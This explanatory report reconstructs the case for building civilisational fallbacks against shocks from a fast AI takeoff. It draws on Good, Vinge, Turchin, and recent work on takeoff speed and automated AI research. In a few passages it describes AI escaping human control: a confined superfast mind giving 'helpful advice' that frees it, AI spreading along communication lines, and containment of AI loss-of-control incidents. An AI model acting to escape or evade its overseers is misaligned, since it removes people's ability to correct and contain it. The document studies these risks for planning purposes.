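# Shocks from a Technological Singularity as a Reason to Prepare a Civilisational Fallback

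## What is the argument for a fallback against singularity shocks?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which minds more capable than human ones drive technological change beyond what people can predict. Writers usually expect artificial intelligence (AI) to bring it about, and some expect the final approach to be very fast. Some people conclude that if change could come too quickly for anyone to react, society should build backup capacity in advance, including food stores, emergency communications, preserved skills, and perhaps shelters where a group could outlast a catastrophe. Critics answer that such shocks are unlikely, too poorly described to plan for, or too powerful for any shelter to survive.

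No known text sets out the whole argument. This report reconstructs it from work on the singularity, refuges, the speed of AI progress and the resilience of infrastructure. The people who did that work mostly did not combine these ideas. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularised the idea of the singularity, had both main parts of the argument in 2005 but did not connect them.

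### Terms

Vinge took the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics, where it marks a point at which the usual rules stop applying, though nothing need become infinite there. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described the trigger as the creation of "creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension", and compared people's grasp of what would follow to a flatworm's grasp of opera. The closest precedent, in Vinge's view, is the rise of humankind among the animals. An ape of a few hundred thousand years ago could not have foreseen farms or cities.

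An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, compressing years of progress into months or less. Suppose a system can do the work of the engineers who built it and needs a year to design its successor. If the successor needs six months to design the next system, that one needs three, and the time keeps halving, the whole series would take two years, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. No physical process keeps halving forever, and if every generation took as long as the last, AI would still improve AI but there would be no explosion. Much therefore depends on the pace of the loop. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers a comparatively moderate version, in which AI that accelerates research delivers a century of technological progress over a few years.

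Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. It is "hard" if it takes days or weeks and "soft" if it takes years. A laboratory whose system matched an average programmer on Monday and outclassed every research group in the world by the following weekend would have gone through a hard takeoff. The same climb, spread over a decade of product releases, would be soft. (Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, ties the term to the growth of the world economy instead.)

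A shock is a harmful change that arrives faster than society can prepare for it once somebody sees it coming. An attack that blacks out a continent a day after the first warning is a shock. Slowly rising seas do enormous damage but are not a shock in this sense, because engineers have decades to raise dykes. Since the definition depends on both the length of the warning and the time needed to prepare, the same event can be a shock in one place and not in another. This is why it matters to act early. A town that hears in June that the harvest will fail is in much less trouble if it filled a granary years ago.

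A fallback is backup capacity, ready in advance, that keeps people alive and essential functions running when normal systems fail, or lets survivors rebuild those functions. A hospital's diesel generator is a small example. Vinge (2012), in *The Disaster Stack*, sketched a much larger fallback with three layers. The bottom layer is a phone network that can provide limited service without the grid, with car batteries powering handsets for some hours. The second is a library of knowledge and disaster plans that volunteers write beforehand and store on their phones. The third is the people themselves, who use the phones' sensors to work out what kind of disaster they are in and then follow the plan that fits.

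One kind of fallback is a refuge, an isolated, stocked place meant to keep a group alive through a catastrophe and help recovery afterwards. Writing for the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, Van Nedervelde, Wang and Wells describe bunkers large enough for babies to be born and children to go to school there.

Resilience is a society's ability to withstand damage and recover from it, as distinct from preventing it. Stronger hospital walls do not prevent an earthquake, but they leave more doctors and patients alive after it. This distinction matters because, as Maher and Baum (2013) observed in *Adaptation to and recovery from global catastrophe*, most earlier work had concentrated on preventing catastrophes and had neglected the people who might survive them. Fallbacks add to resilience, but a society can also be resilient without one, for instance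 because it buys its food from many independent suppliers.

### The five premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. AI progress may accelerate sharply.
2. The acceleration may cause harm suddenly, with less warning than preparation requires.
3. The harm may be severe and yet survivable.
4. Backup built beforehand would make a difference to who survives or how well they recover.
5. That difference is worth what the backup costs.

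Therefore society should prepare a fallback now, before anyone can say exactly what it is for.

Whether automated AI research could speed up progress that sharply is a technical question, and sceptics have reasons to expect slower change. But acceleration alone does no harm, since a laboratory can make ten years of progress in one without causing a power cut. The argument must therefore also explain how the speed of a takeoff turns change into a shock.

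Whether people could survive singularity shocks depends on what form the shocks could take, and on whether any have already occurred. The term is used loosely to cover both an AI-assisted attack on power grids and a superintelligent system trying to kill everyone, but a food store could help only in the case of the grid attack.

Whether a backup would make a difference depends on whether it would survive such a shock and whether its survival would matter. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who studied refuges, found that they suit only a narrow range of catastrophes. Other open questions are what backup people would need if infrastructure failed or governments had to shut it down, and whether anyone can prepare for a shock that nobody can describe. The last premise depends on whether a fallback is worth its cost compared with prevention, since the same money and attention could go towards making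 the shock less likely.

A little arithmetic shows how the premises combine. Let *a* be the chance of sharp acceleration, *s* the chance that it then causes sudden harm of the relevant severity, *v* the chance that this harm is survivable, and *d* the amount by which a fallback raises the chance of recovery in that case. The fallback then adds

*a* × *s* × *v* × *d*

to the overall chance of coming through. If the first three are each one half and *d* is one tenth, the product is 0.0125, or one and a quarter percentage points. These figures are purely illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of any of them. They do show that the argument can tolerate a good deal of doubt about each premise, because the word "may" asks for so little and the stakes are so large. They also show that it cannot tolerate a zero. If every shock fast enough to matter would destroy the fallback too, then *d* is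 nil and the other terms are irrelevant.

A faster and more complete takeoff gives a stronger reason to prepare in advance, but it also makes a bunker or a grain store less likely to help against what follows. In a slow takeoff, a grain store would still be useful, but there would be time to build it after the warning signs appeared. The argument is therefore strongest for takeoffs between these extremes, which are too fast for people to build a fallback once they begin but cause damage that people could survive. The main dispute is over how wide that range is.

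If the argument fails, asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war are still independent reasons to have fallbacks. AI acceleration would no longer be an additional reason, and it would not make the work more urgent than those older dangers already do.

### Good's feedback loop

The classic source for the first premise is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), an essay by the statistician I. J. Good. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that human intelligence would fall far behind. He added that people would never have to invent anything again after the first such machine, provided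 it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

The inference from the definition is short and hard to resist, but Good did not say how long each round of redesign would take. On the step from human-level to ultraintelligent machinery, he said only that doubling the cost of a machine of ordinary human ability would probably be enough. He also thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, and none was. That failure counts against his timetable, but not against the argument that such machines could design better ones.

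Good's practical conclusion was close to the opposite of preparing a fallback. The essay opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. A contemporary economist had valued J. M. Keynes's contribution to the world at 100,000 million pounds or more, and Good suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. Good conceded that the value could be negative. Good (1959) had been blunter about the danger in an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. There Good expected the explosion to end in either a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters, and held that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. In both texts safety depends on getting the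 machine right, and neither proposes a fallback in case that fails.

### Vinge's two warnings

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's loop and added that the event setting it off would probably surprise even the researchers involved, and that the human era might be over within a month or two of that event, or even a day or two. He also argued that prevention would fail. The economic and military advantage at stake was so great that a ban would only ensure that somebody else built the machine first. Confinement would fail too, because a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to devise "helpful advice" that would also set it free.

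Vinge then turned to intelligence amplification, the use of computers to make people more capable, so that humans might grow into the superhuman intelligence. He did not propose a backup here, although the essay's subtitle is "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era".

Vinge (2005) gave the clearest description of a hard takeoff as a shock twelve years later, at a conference in September. He contrasted a soft takeoff, which would last years and have a debatable start and end, with a hard takeoff, which would last "perhaps less than 100 hours" and have no obvious precursors. A hard takeoff would begin so abruptly that it would resemble a natural disaster more than a social or technological change, with warning signs like those of an avalanche or an earthquake. He imagined it as the side effect of an innocent experiment, a marketing coup that its creators may not have intended, or the climax of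 a military arms race.

In the talk, Vinge proposed trying for a soft takeoff, again through intelligence amplification, so that researchers can keep up as events approach the edge. He did not propose stockpiling and rehearsing, the usual response to natural disasters, though his comparison with them seems to invite it. On the same slide, he called a hard takeoff "quite possibly beyond any rational planning".

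Five months earlier, at a meeting of computer-systems specialists, Vinge had given a different warning and proposed a modest fallback. Vinge (2005), in *Hardware Trends and Software Futures*, laid out four scenarios, the first titled "The Machines Stop". Vinge worried more about semiconductors than software, because a variety of independent programs is unlikely to fail all at once, whereas chips are in nearly everything and certain parts are identical everywhere. An electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy that destroys electronics) is only the most obvious way to lose them together. Vinge blamed the neglect of this danger on a psychological blind spot. When a habit carries a catastrophic risk that nobody can quantify but brings ever larger rewards, people happily ignore the risk. Vinge proposed that society encourage hobbyists who work with pre-semiconductor technology, which would not save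 a large number of lives but "might save civilization".

That is a full fallback, with skills kept alive in advance for the day the normal system fails. But in the same talk the singularity is a separate scenario, the third, with a different future for computing power. In "The Machines Stop" computing power rises and then collapses, while the singularity requires it to keep rising until it produces humanity's successors. The hobbyists are insurance against computers failing, whereas a hard takeoff involves computers becoming far more capable than expected. They would help after a takeoff only if it, or people's attempts to halt it, could bring down the systems that run on chips, and Vinge does not make that claim in either of his two talks.

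Vinge followed the same pattern in 2007, in the talk on futures without a singularity, calling self-sufficient settlements away from Earth humanity's best hope for long-term survival. He based this on the risks of nuclear war, environmental damage and a "Wheel of Time", in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. He admitted that we know almost nothing about such cycles, except that the worst of them could probably kill everyone. For a future with a singularity, he thought long-term planning was impractical almost by definition. In a note to the slides, he denied that space settlement is a way to evade the singularity. He added that settlements would probably be important in that future too, but would be "embedded in inconceivabilities". This means that Vinge saw no way to reason about the use of backups in such a future, though he did not say they would be useless.

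The word "fallback" does appear once in connection with the singularity, in Stewart Brand's summary of the 2007 talk. According to Brand, Vinge doubted that AIs would exterminate humanity, because they would be wise enough to keep people as "a fallback and backup", since human intelligence can function without massive connectivity. This makes humans the fallback for a machine civilisation. Brand asked how long AIs would be clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain, and Vinge replied, "About four hours." He was presumably joking, though the answer is in keeping with the hundred hours of 2005.

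Even the Disaster Stack, Vinge's most detailed plan for a backup, never mentions the singularity. It covers emergencies from lost car keys to a giant meteor strike, and it runs on smartphones, so it depends on the component that the April 2005 talk identified as the point of failure. Vinge acknowledged that an electromagnetic pulse would force drastic changes to it. In *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, presented the same year at a conference about the singularity, Vinge (2012) hoped for a different safeguard, that the first greater-than-human intelligence would consist of hundreds of millions of people working together through the Internet, who could then guide whatever came after.

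### Plan A and Plan B

The Lifeboat Foundation came nearer to joining the two ideas. Its mission, in place by 2006 according to Wikipedia's *Lifeboat Foundation*, is to help humanity survive dangerous technologies "as we move towards a technological singularity", and its aims include self-sustaining space colonies "in case the other defensive strategies fail". The foundation's *Save Humanity* argues that technologies of unprecedented power are advancing at an exponentially accelerating pace and that slowing them down is usually not feasible, so the sensible course is to speed up defences and also support bunkers and colonies.

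The foundation does argue from acceleration to the need for a backup, but the steps in between are weak. It presents its bunkers as a fallback in case its programmes against biological and nanotechnological attack fail. For hostile AI it has a separate programme, which aims at prevention by supporting the building of friendly systems. The foundation also claims that simple measures could cut deaths in a disaster by a factor of 10 to 50, but it gives no calculation, and the claim concerns nuclear explosions, hurricanes and earthquakes.

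Alexey Turchin, a researcher on catastrophic risk, treats the relation between backup and prevention more carefully. His *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018) borrows a scheme from nuclear safety engineering, in which Plan A is to prevent the catastrophe and Plan B is to survive it. The plans take effect in sequence, but people must prepare them at the same time, because once Plan A has visibly failed it is too late to start on Plan B. This point is the most useful contribution to the reconstructed argument because it explains why anything less than complete confidence in prevention is no reason to delay the backup.

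Turchin's Plan B has three branches. Resilience includes food stockpiles, better medicine and a greater variety of habitats and ways of life. Escape means colonising space, with Elon Musk's proposed settlement on Mars as the best-known case. Hiding means refuges, and Turchin favours old nuclear submarines, remote islands and bunkers as fairly cheap options. Turchin and Brian Green had earlier estimated that submarine refuges would cost from $1 million to $100 billion and take 5 to 30 years to prepare. Preparation could therefore take longer than a takeoff of a hundred hours or even several years, so it would have to start before the takeoff does.

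Turchin also argues that faster progress should raise interest in Plan B. On this view, prevention means keeping dangerous technologies out of dangerous hands. As technology gets cheaper and more powerful, more people can use it to do harm, so prevention requires ever closer monitoring of everyone. Some attempts at prevention are also dangerous in themselves. A superintelligent AI built to guard the world would allow no second try if it went wrong, while a submarine full of supplies poses no comparable threat.

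Turchin nonetheless ranks prevention well ahead. If a catastrophe were otherwise certain and humanity tried only one plan, Turchin estimates that some version of Plan A would have a 10 per cent chance of averting it and Plan B a 1 per cent chance. These are personal judgements, not the output of a model, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. Turchin's reason for rating Plan B so low is more informative. Refuges on Earth would help in only a small range of catastrophes, such as medium-sized asteroid impacts and some biological risks, and space colonies would do very little against a dangerous AI that can travel along communication lines. Turchin, who gave the backup argument its clearest structure, thus doubted that two of its three branches would work against AI itself.

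The remaining branch is resilience, where recent work on AI supplies the link missing from Vinge's talks. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that an intelligence explosion would bring challenges in such rapid succession that many of them will not go well unless people prepare beforehand. Their list runs from new weapons to the rights of digital beings, and much of the preparation they have in mind concerns laws and institutions. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) is closer to the approach of the hobbyists of 2005. It covers incidents in which AI systems escape control and the authorities have to contain them, and argues that infrastructure must be able to withstand the containment measures themselves, with electric power and food supply as the most critical concerns.

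## How does the speed of takeoff turn change into a shock?

Whether a threat becomes a shock depends on the warning time, which runs from the first credible sign of the threat to the harm, and the preparation time, which is how long it takes to build a defence once work begins. A takeoff can produce a shock by shortening the warning time so much more than the preparation time that the harm arrives before the defence is ready.

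Let *W* be the warning time and *P* the preparation time at today's pace. Suppose AI makes the threat approach *k* times faster and lets people build the defence *m* times faster. The harm then comes first if

*W*/*k* < *P*/*m*, which is the same as *k*/*m* > *W*/*P*.

The ratio *W*/*P* is the margin society already has, and *k*/*m* is the factor by which the threat speeds up relative to the defence. If both speed up equally, *k*/*m* equals one and a society with a comfortable margin keeps it, even in a very fast takeoff.

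### An illustrative case

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous technology is ten years away at today's pace of progress and people can already see it coming. The defence would take three years, nearly all of it physical work such as building plants and installing equipment. Work could therefore start seven years from now and still finish in time. If AI makes progress ten times faster, the technology arrives in one year. But the physical work only goes twice as fast, so even if it starts immediately, the defence takes eighteen months and comes six months late. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

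| Case | Threat arrives after | Defence ready after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 10 years | 3 years | 7 years to spare |
| Threat ten times faster, defence twice as fast | 12 months | 18 months | 6 months late |
| Same, but people need 3 months to agree to start | 12 months | 21 months | 9 months late |
| Same as the second row, but one of the three years is design work, which goes ten times faster | 12 months | 13.2 months | 1.2 months late |
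| Threat and defence both ten times faster | 12 months | 3.6 months | 8.4 months to spare |
| Same as the second row, but builders did two of the three years' work beforehand | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months to spare |

The last row illustrates the case for preparing a fallback. Work done before the acceleration is worth more than its share of the schedule suggests, because it replaces the steps that would otherwise delay everything else.

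The example also assumes that the tenfold speed-up happens overnight. If the pace instead climbed evenly from today's level to ten times that level over eighteen months, the threat would arrive after about twenty months, and a defence built at double speed throughout would be ready two months earlier. How quickly an acceleration builds can therefore matter as much as its peak.

### Uneven acceleration

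MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast of a century of progress in a decade on estimates of research effort. Global research effort now grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They calculate that progress at ten times the usual rate would require effort to rise about 600-fold over the decade, and they expect AI to increase it by far more than that once it matches human researchers.

One thought experiment conveys the pace by squeezing the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. In this version, scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that if they had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, they would have taken a course "quite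 different and filled with far more risks".

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, though, that history would turn out the same if everything ran ten times faster, because a president who also thought ten times faster would not feel hurried. So they offer a second thought experiment, in which technology develops on its usual schedule but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People then have a tenth of the usual time to understand and respond to each development. Institutions also have fixed schedules, which faster research does not shorten. In 2020 the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the rules require fifteen days' public notice.

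Research would speed up unevenly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. An obvious objection to their forecast is that extra thinking cannot speed up a clinical trial. They reply, in part, that overall progress is an average, so other fields could supply a century's worth of advances even if medicine and high-energy physics stood still. This may answer the objection, but defence would suffer, because protections that depend on factories and clinics would fall further behind as more of the progress came from computation alone.

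The clearest example comes from Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. Once designed, a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to recipients one at a time. An outbreak that doubles every week grows sixteenfold in four weeks, roughly the delay before the regulator's meeting in 2020, and about a thousandfold in ten weeks.

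The order in which capabilities and safeguards arrive can widen the gap. Chan and colleagues worry that models that can help with biological weapons might arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse. They are less pessimistic about computer security, because attacks and defences could both move at the speed of AI, though organisations may still be slow to put the defences in place.

Threats have physical steps too. Somebody has to make the virus, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes the screening of DNA orders among the measures that build resilience to this risk. A much larger nuclear arsenal would require mines, reactors and factories, so AI would not obviously speed up the building of missiles more than the building of shelters. Uneven acceleration therefore favours attackers when the threat reproduces itself or consists mainly of information and the defence consists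 mainly of physical things, but not in general.

Even that advantage might be temporary. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that robots will eventually build factories that make more robots, which would also speed up physical defences. They estimate that a new power plant or high-tech factory now takes about one to three years to build, though in an extreme case Tesla took ten months in Shanghai. Until construction becomes much faster, any defence that needs new industrial capacity will take roughly that long at a minimum. The most dangerous period would be the years in which AI has automated research but not yet construction.

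### Definitions of takeoff speed

Arguments about fast and slow takeoffs often go wrong because writers measure speed in different ways. The simplest measure is calendar time, which Vinge used to separate hard takeoffs from soft ones. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* sets out three categories used by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A three-year takeoff is therefore soft by Vinge's definition but moderate by Bostrom's. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to the book, the category matters because it affects which responses are feasible.

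Writers also choose different start and end points for takeoff. Bostrom measured it from human-level AI to radical superintelligence. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson started earlier, with AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks (weighted by economic value), and ended at 100 per cent. Davidson predicted that this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year, according to the review *Davidson on takeoff speeds*. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) starts with a model that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. It adopts an estimate of 18 months at full speed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These estimates need not conflict, because they cover different parts of takeoff. None of them is the warning time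 for a particular threat, which may begin and end at any point during takeoff.

In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff would therefore mean growth of about 19 per cent a year, against roughly 3 per cent in an ordinary year. AI Impacts found only two apparent exceptions in the historical record to the pattern of a slower doubling coming before a faster one, both before 3000 BC.

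This measure is attractive as a warning because nobody could overlook four such years. But output may respond late. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that AI could progress steadily and still have no major effect on the economy until it is close to transforming it. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI sector starts at a thousandth of world output and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy stands still. It adds no more than 2 per cent to output in any of the first five years, but adds a third in the tenth. Although the sector grows at the same rate throughout, a finance minister watching total output would see little change in those first five years.

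The economic measure has a more serious gap. An engineered pandemic does not require 19 per cent growth, so such a disaster could strike while growth was still normal. The takeoff would still count as slow if the economy recovered and later boomed in the right order.

Speed can also mean a jump above trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* measures such a jump by how many years of progress, at previous rates, an advance delivers at once. A jump of 10 to 100 years is a moderate discontinuity, and one of 100 years or more is large. This measure captures surprise better than the others. If a technology arrives twenty years ahead of trend, anyone who planned by the trend loses twenty years of expected warning.

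A jump is neither necessary nor sufficient for a shock, however. The advance may have no dangerous use, and steep but smooth progress can also outpace a defence. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than its neighbour but the slope is still very steep. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes Christiano's expectation that merely very powerful AI will precede incredibly powerful AI, probably by years, but adds that progress could still be continuous if the gap were much shorter. A gap of a few weeks would be too short to build a vaccine plant.

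### Fast inside the laboratory, slow outside

All these measures require someone who is in a position to take them. The companies that build advanced AI use it internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that these companies could substantially automate AI research without outsiders being able to see it. They add that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover this internal use or do not specify what companies must measure.

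Slow effects outside a laboratory are therefore weak evidence of slow progress within it. Surveyed AI researchers seem to expect a very long delay between a capability and its effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, discusses a large survey in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. The exact gap means little, because the wording of such questions can shift the answers by a decade or more. But if even a small part of the gap is real, most workplaces could look ordinary long after the dangerous capability exists.

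Slow adoption offers some protection, because a system that nobody outside the laboratory can use can do little harm outside it, except by escaping. But the protection can end abruptly, because copying a model is much quicker than reorganising a hospital or a power company around it. Suppose a laboratory discovers in January that its newest model can plan attacks on water systems, and thieves steal the model in September. The water companies would have to build the defence, but they would have had none of the laboratory's eight months' warning.

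Publishing open models, which anyone can download and run, can have a similar effect without any theft. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that these models trail the best closed ones by four months. On that estimate, about four months after a company released a product with a dangerous capability, people could run something comparable without the company's restrictions. That may be enough time to repair software, but building a new factory takes far longer.

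Defenders can download the same models, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the net risk of a release depend on whether defences adapt faster than capabilities improve and attackers gain access. It also concludes that the same model can be above or below the threshold of acceptable risk, depending on how resilient the receiving society is at the time. This applies the earlier comparison of *W* with *P* to a single release.

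Better reporting would lengthen the warning without slowing AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that no single advance will alarm people enough for them to agree that something serious is under way. They suggest choosing a trigger in advance, such as the point at which AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. Sarma and colleagues propose a similar threshold and add that annual assessments would be too slow if development is rapid. The threshold may be close. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. This measure is not quite the same as the proposed thresholds, and it comes from one company's voluntary disclosure, but a yearly review could have missed the whole rise.

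### Does the argument need a hard takeoff?

Sceptics could reply that only a hard takeoff would justify building a fallback in advance. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, includes the optimistic version of this reply, that society has time to observe, debate and respond as long as takeoff is not fast.

The reply is mistaken because the warning time for a particular threat can be much shorter than the takeoff itself. In a five-year takeoff, AI might go from being little help in designing pathogens to being expert at it in four months. According to *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a slow takeoff would bring massive economic and technological change well before AI becomes superhuman, and is more likely overall to end well but not unambiguously safer. A slow takeoff could even bring more separate shocks than a fast one, because people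 would have more time to misuse moderately capable systems.

However, Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that AI could become superhuman in a few fields long before it does so in general. Early success in mathematics or hacking would then alert people to what was coming in other fields, though too late to help the owners of the first systems hacked.

The sceptics have a stronger case on whether to build now. In a soft takeoff, people can start after the first signs appear. The 18 months in *Agreements Have a Clock* can serve as a test. In that time a town could buy and store a year's grain, but it could not build a submarine refuge, which Turchin and Green estimate takes at least five years. So waiting does little harm for the parts of a fallback that can be built well within the likely warning time, but work on parts that take longer has to start before the signs appear, even if the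 takeoff is soft.

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply much the same test to problems that people might leave to future AI. They see little point in a long manual search for new drugs if AI will soon do it far better. They would start early if the problem will arrive before AI can help with it, if the chance to act will pass, or if the work has a long lead time, as treaties and training people do. Waiting also has advantages in a soft takeoff. Builders would know more about the threat and have better tools and probably more money. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that societies tend to spend more on safety as they grow richer.

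But late preparation could take longer than expected, for two reasons. If every country orders generators in the same month, most will wait much longer than a single hospital would today. And few people know how long their defences would take to set up, or whether they would work, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts at resilience to AI as uneven and largely untested. A prudent planner would allow a wide margin before relying on the warning.

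MacAskill and Moorhouse base their case for acting early on what they call the evidence dilemma. By the time anyone is certain that an intelligence explosion will happen, it will be too late to prepare, just as nobody can insure a house once smoke is coming under the door. The comparison best fits a hard takeoff, in which certainty and harm arrive almost together. In a soft takeoff, people could act on many signs before they were certain. MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that much of the preparation would waste little if the explosion never comes. But the measures they list are mostly institutional, such as agreeing on rules or training officials, and the claim does not obviously apply to bunkers.

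One of their suggestions is to start the intelligence explosion sooner. They argue that this would leave less room for sudden improvement in software and make the fastest period of change more manageable. It would give people longer warning during the takeoff but less time before it, when they would have to start work on a refuge that takes five years. Stretching out the takeoff this way would therefore help people who can wait for a warning before acting more than those who must start earlier.

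## Could automated AI research speed up progress that sharply?

Good argued that a machine able to design machines would design better ones, but did not say how long each round would take. Later researchers have tried to estimate this. The answer depends on whether the extra research workers that better AI provides speed progress up more than the growing difficulty of new discoveries slows it down.

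### The loop

Chan and colleagues concentrate on a feedback loop in software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. A company has AI systems propose ideas, write code and run experiments for its own research, which improves its software, meaning its algorithms, training data and working methods. The same chips can then run more AI researchers, or more capable ones. Those researchers look for further improvements, which the company can use almost at once. Better chips would help too, but they usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

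Automated AI research could give a company the equivalent of millions of human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a fragment of a word). On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would match the daily work of 20 million researchers, though they allow for a tenfold error in either direction. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's systems. OpenAI would also have to stop using that computing power to serve customers.

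Twenty million researchers would not make research thousands of times faster. Many would duplicate each other's work or wait for the same experiments to finish, and the easy discoveries would soon run out.

### Returns to research effort

A simple model from the economics of innovation includes both effects. It is a drastic simplification, since it leaves out limits on computing power and data. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured for example by how little computing it needs to reach a given result, and let *E* be research effort. Then, leaving out a constant,

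growth rate of *A* = *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If it is 1, doubling the workforce doubles the pace, and if it is lower, some of the extra work is wasted. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate when the software is twice as good.

Suppose AI now does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as good can run twice as many researchers, so *E* doubles whenever *A* does. The larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the increased difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. The ratio *r* = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. If *r* is above 1, the workforce effect is stronger, and each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer, and if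 *r* is exactly 1, each takes the same time.

The table shows the difference. Each case starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues use as an estimate of the current pace.

| Returns to research effort | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.8 (λ = 0.8, β = 1) | 4.5 months | 7.8 months | 15.7 months | 7.6 years |
| *r* = 1 (λ = 1, β = 1) | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
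| *r* = 1.4 (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01) | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 12 days | 1.5 years |

In the first row, AI is still improving AI, and software quality rises about a thousandfold in under eight years. But progress keeps slowing, so this is not an explosion.

If the pattern in the last row continued indefinitely, software would double infinitely many times within 19 months. That is impossible, because some research has to happen in sequence and chips can only run so fast. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1. The model can therefore describe at most the early part of an explosion, not how far it would go.

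### Estimates of r

The main estimates of *r* come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They compared growth in research effort with growth in software efficiency, using the number of published papers in a field as a stand-in for effort. Their central estimates for three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, and the only one whose 90 per cent interval (1.07 to 3.21) lies wholly above 1. The interval is 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

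Chan and colleagues based a forecast on the average estimates for the three subfields, which are the exponents in the last row of the table. In their forecast, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 31 per cent, so progress reaches ten times today's pace after eight or nine doublings. That takes about 17 months once AI research is fully automated.

This forecast is very sensitive to *r*. If *r* were 1.1 and β stayed the same, the pace would take about five years to rise tenfold. The software would also have to become about eight billion times better (some 33 doublings), and it might well reach physical limits first. At *r* = 1.4, it would need to improve only a few hundredfold. So an *r* slightly above 1 would meet the formal condition for an explosion but would not necessarily produce a sharp one.

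The forecast is conservative in one respect. It assumes that progress starts at today's pace on the first day of full automation, which leaves out any immediate jump from replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of artificial ones.

Its inputs are weak, as Ho and Whitfill stress. Counting papers on language models misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the "residual connections" in modern models, which owe much to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, so they assumed the rate was constant. Economists also designed the model for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, not for a workforce that grows by orders of magnitude within a few years.

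Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period the estimates cover. Some of the apparent gains from research may have come from bigger computers, in which case the true *r* is lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and counting them would raise *r*.

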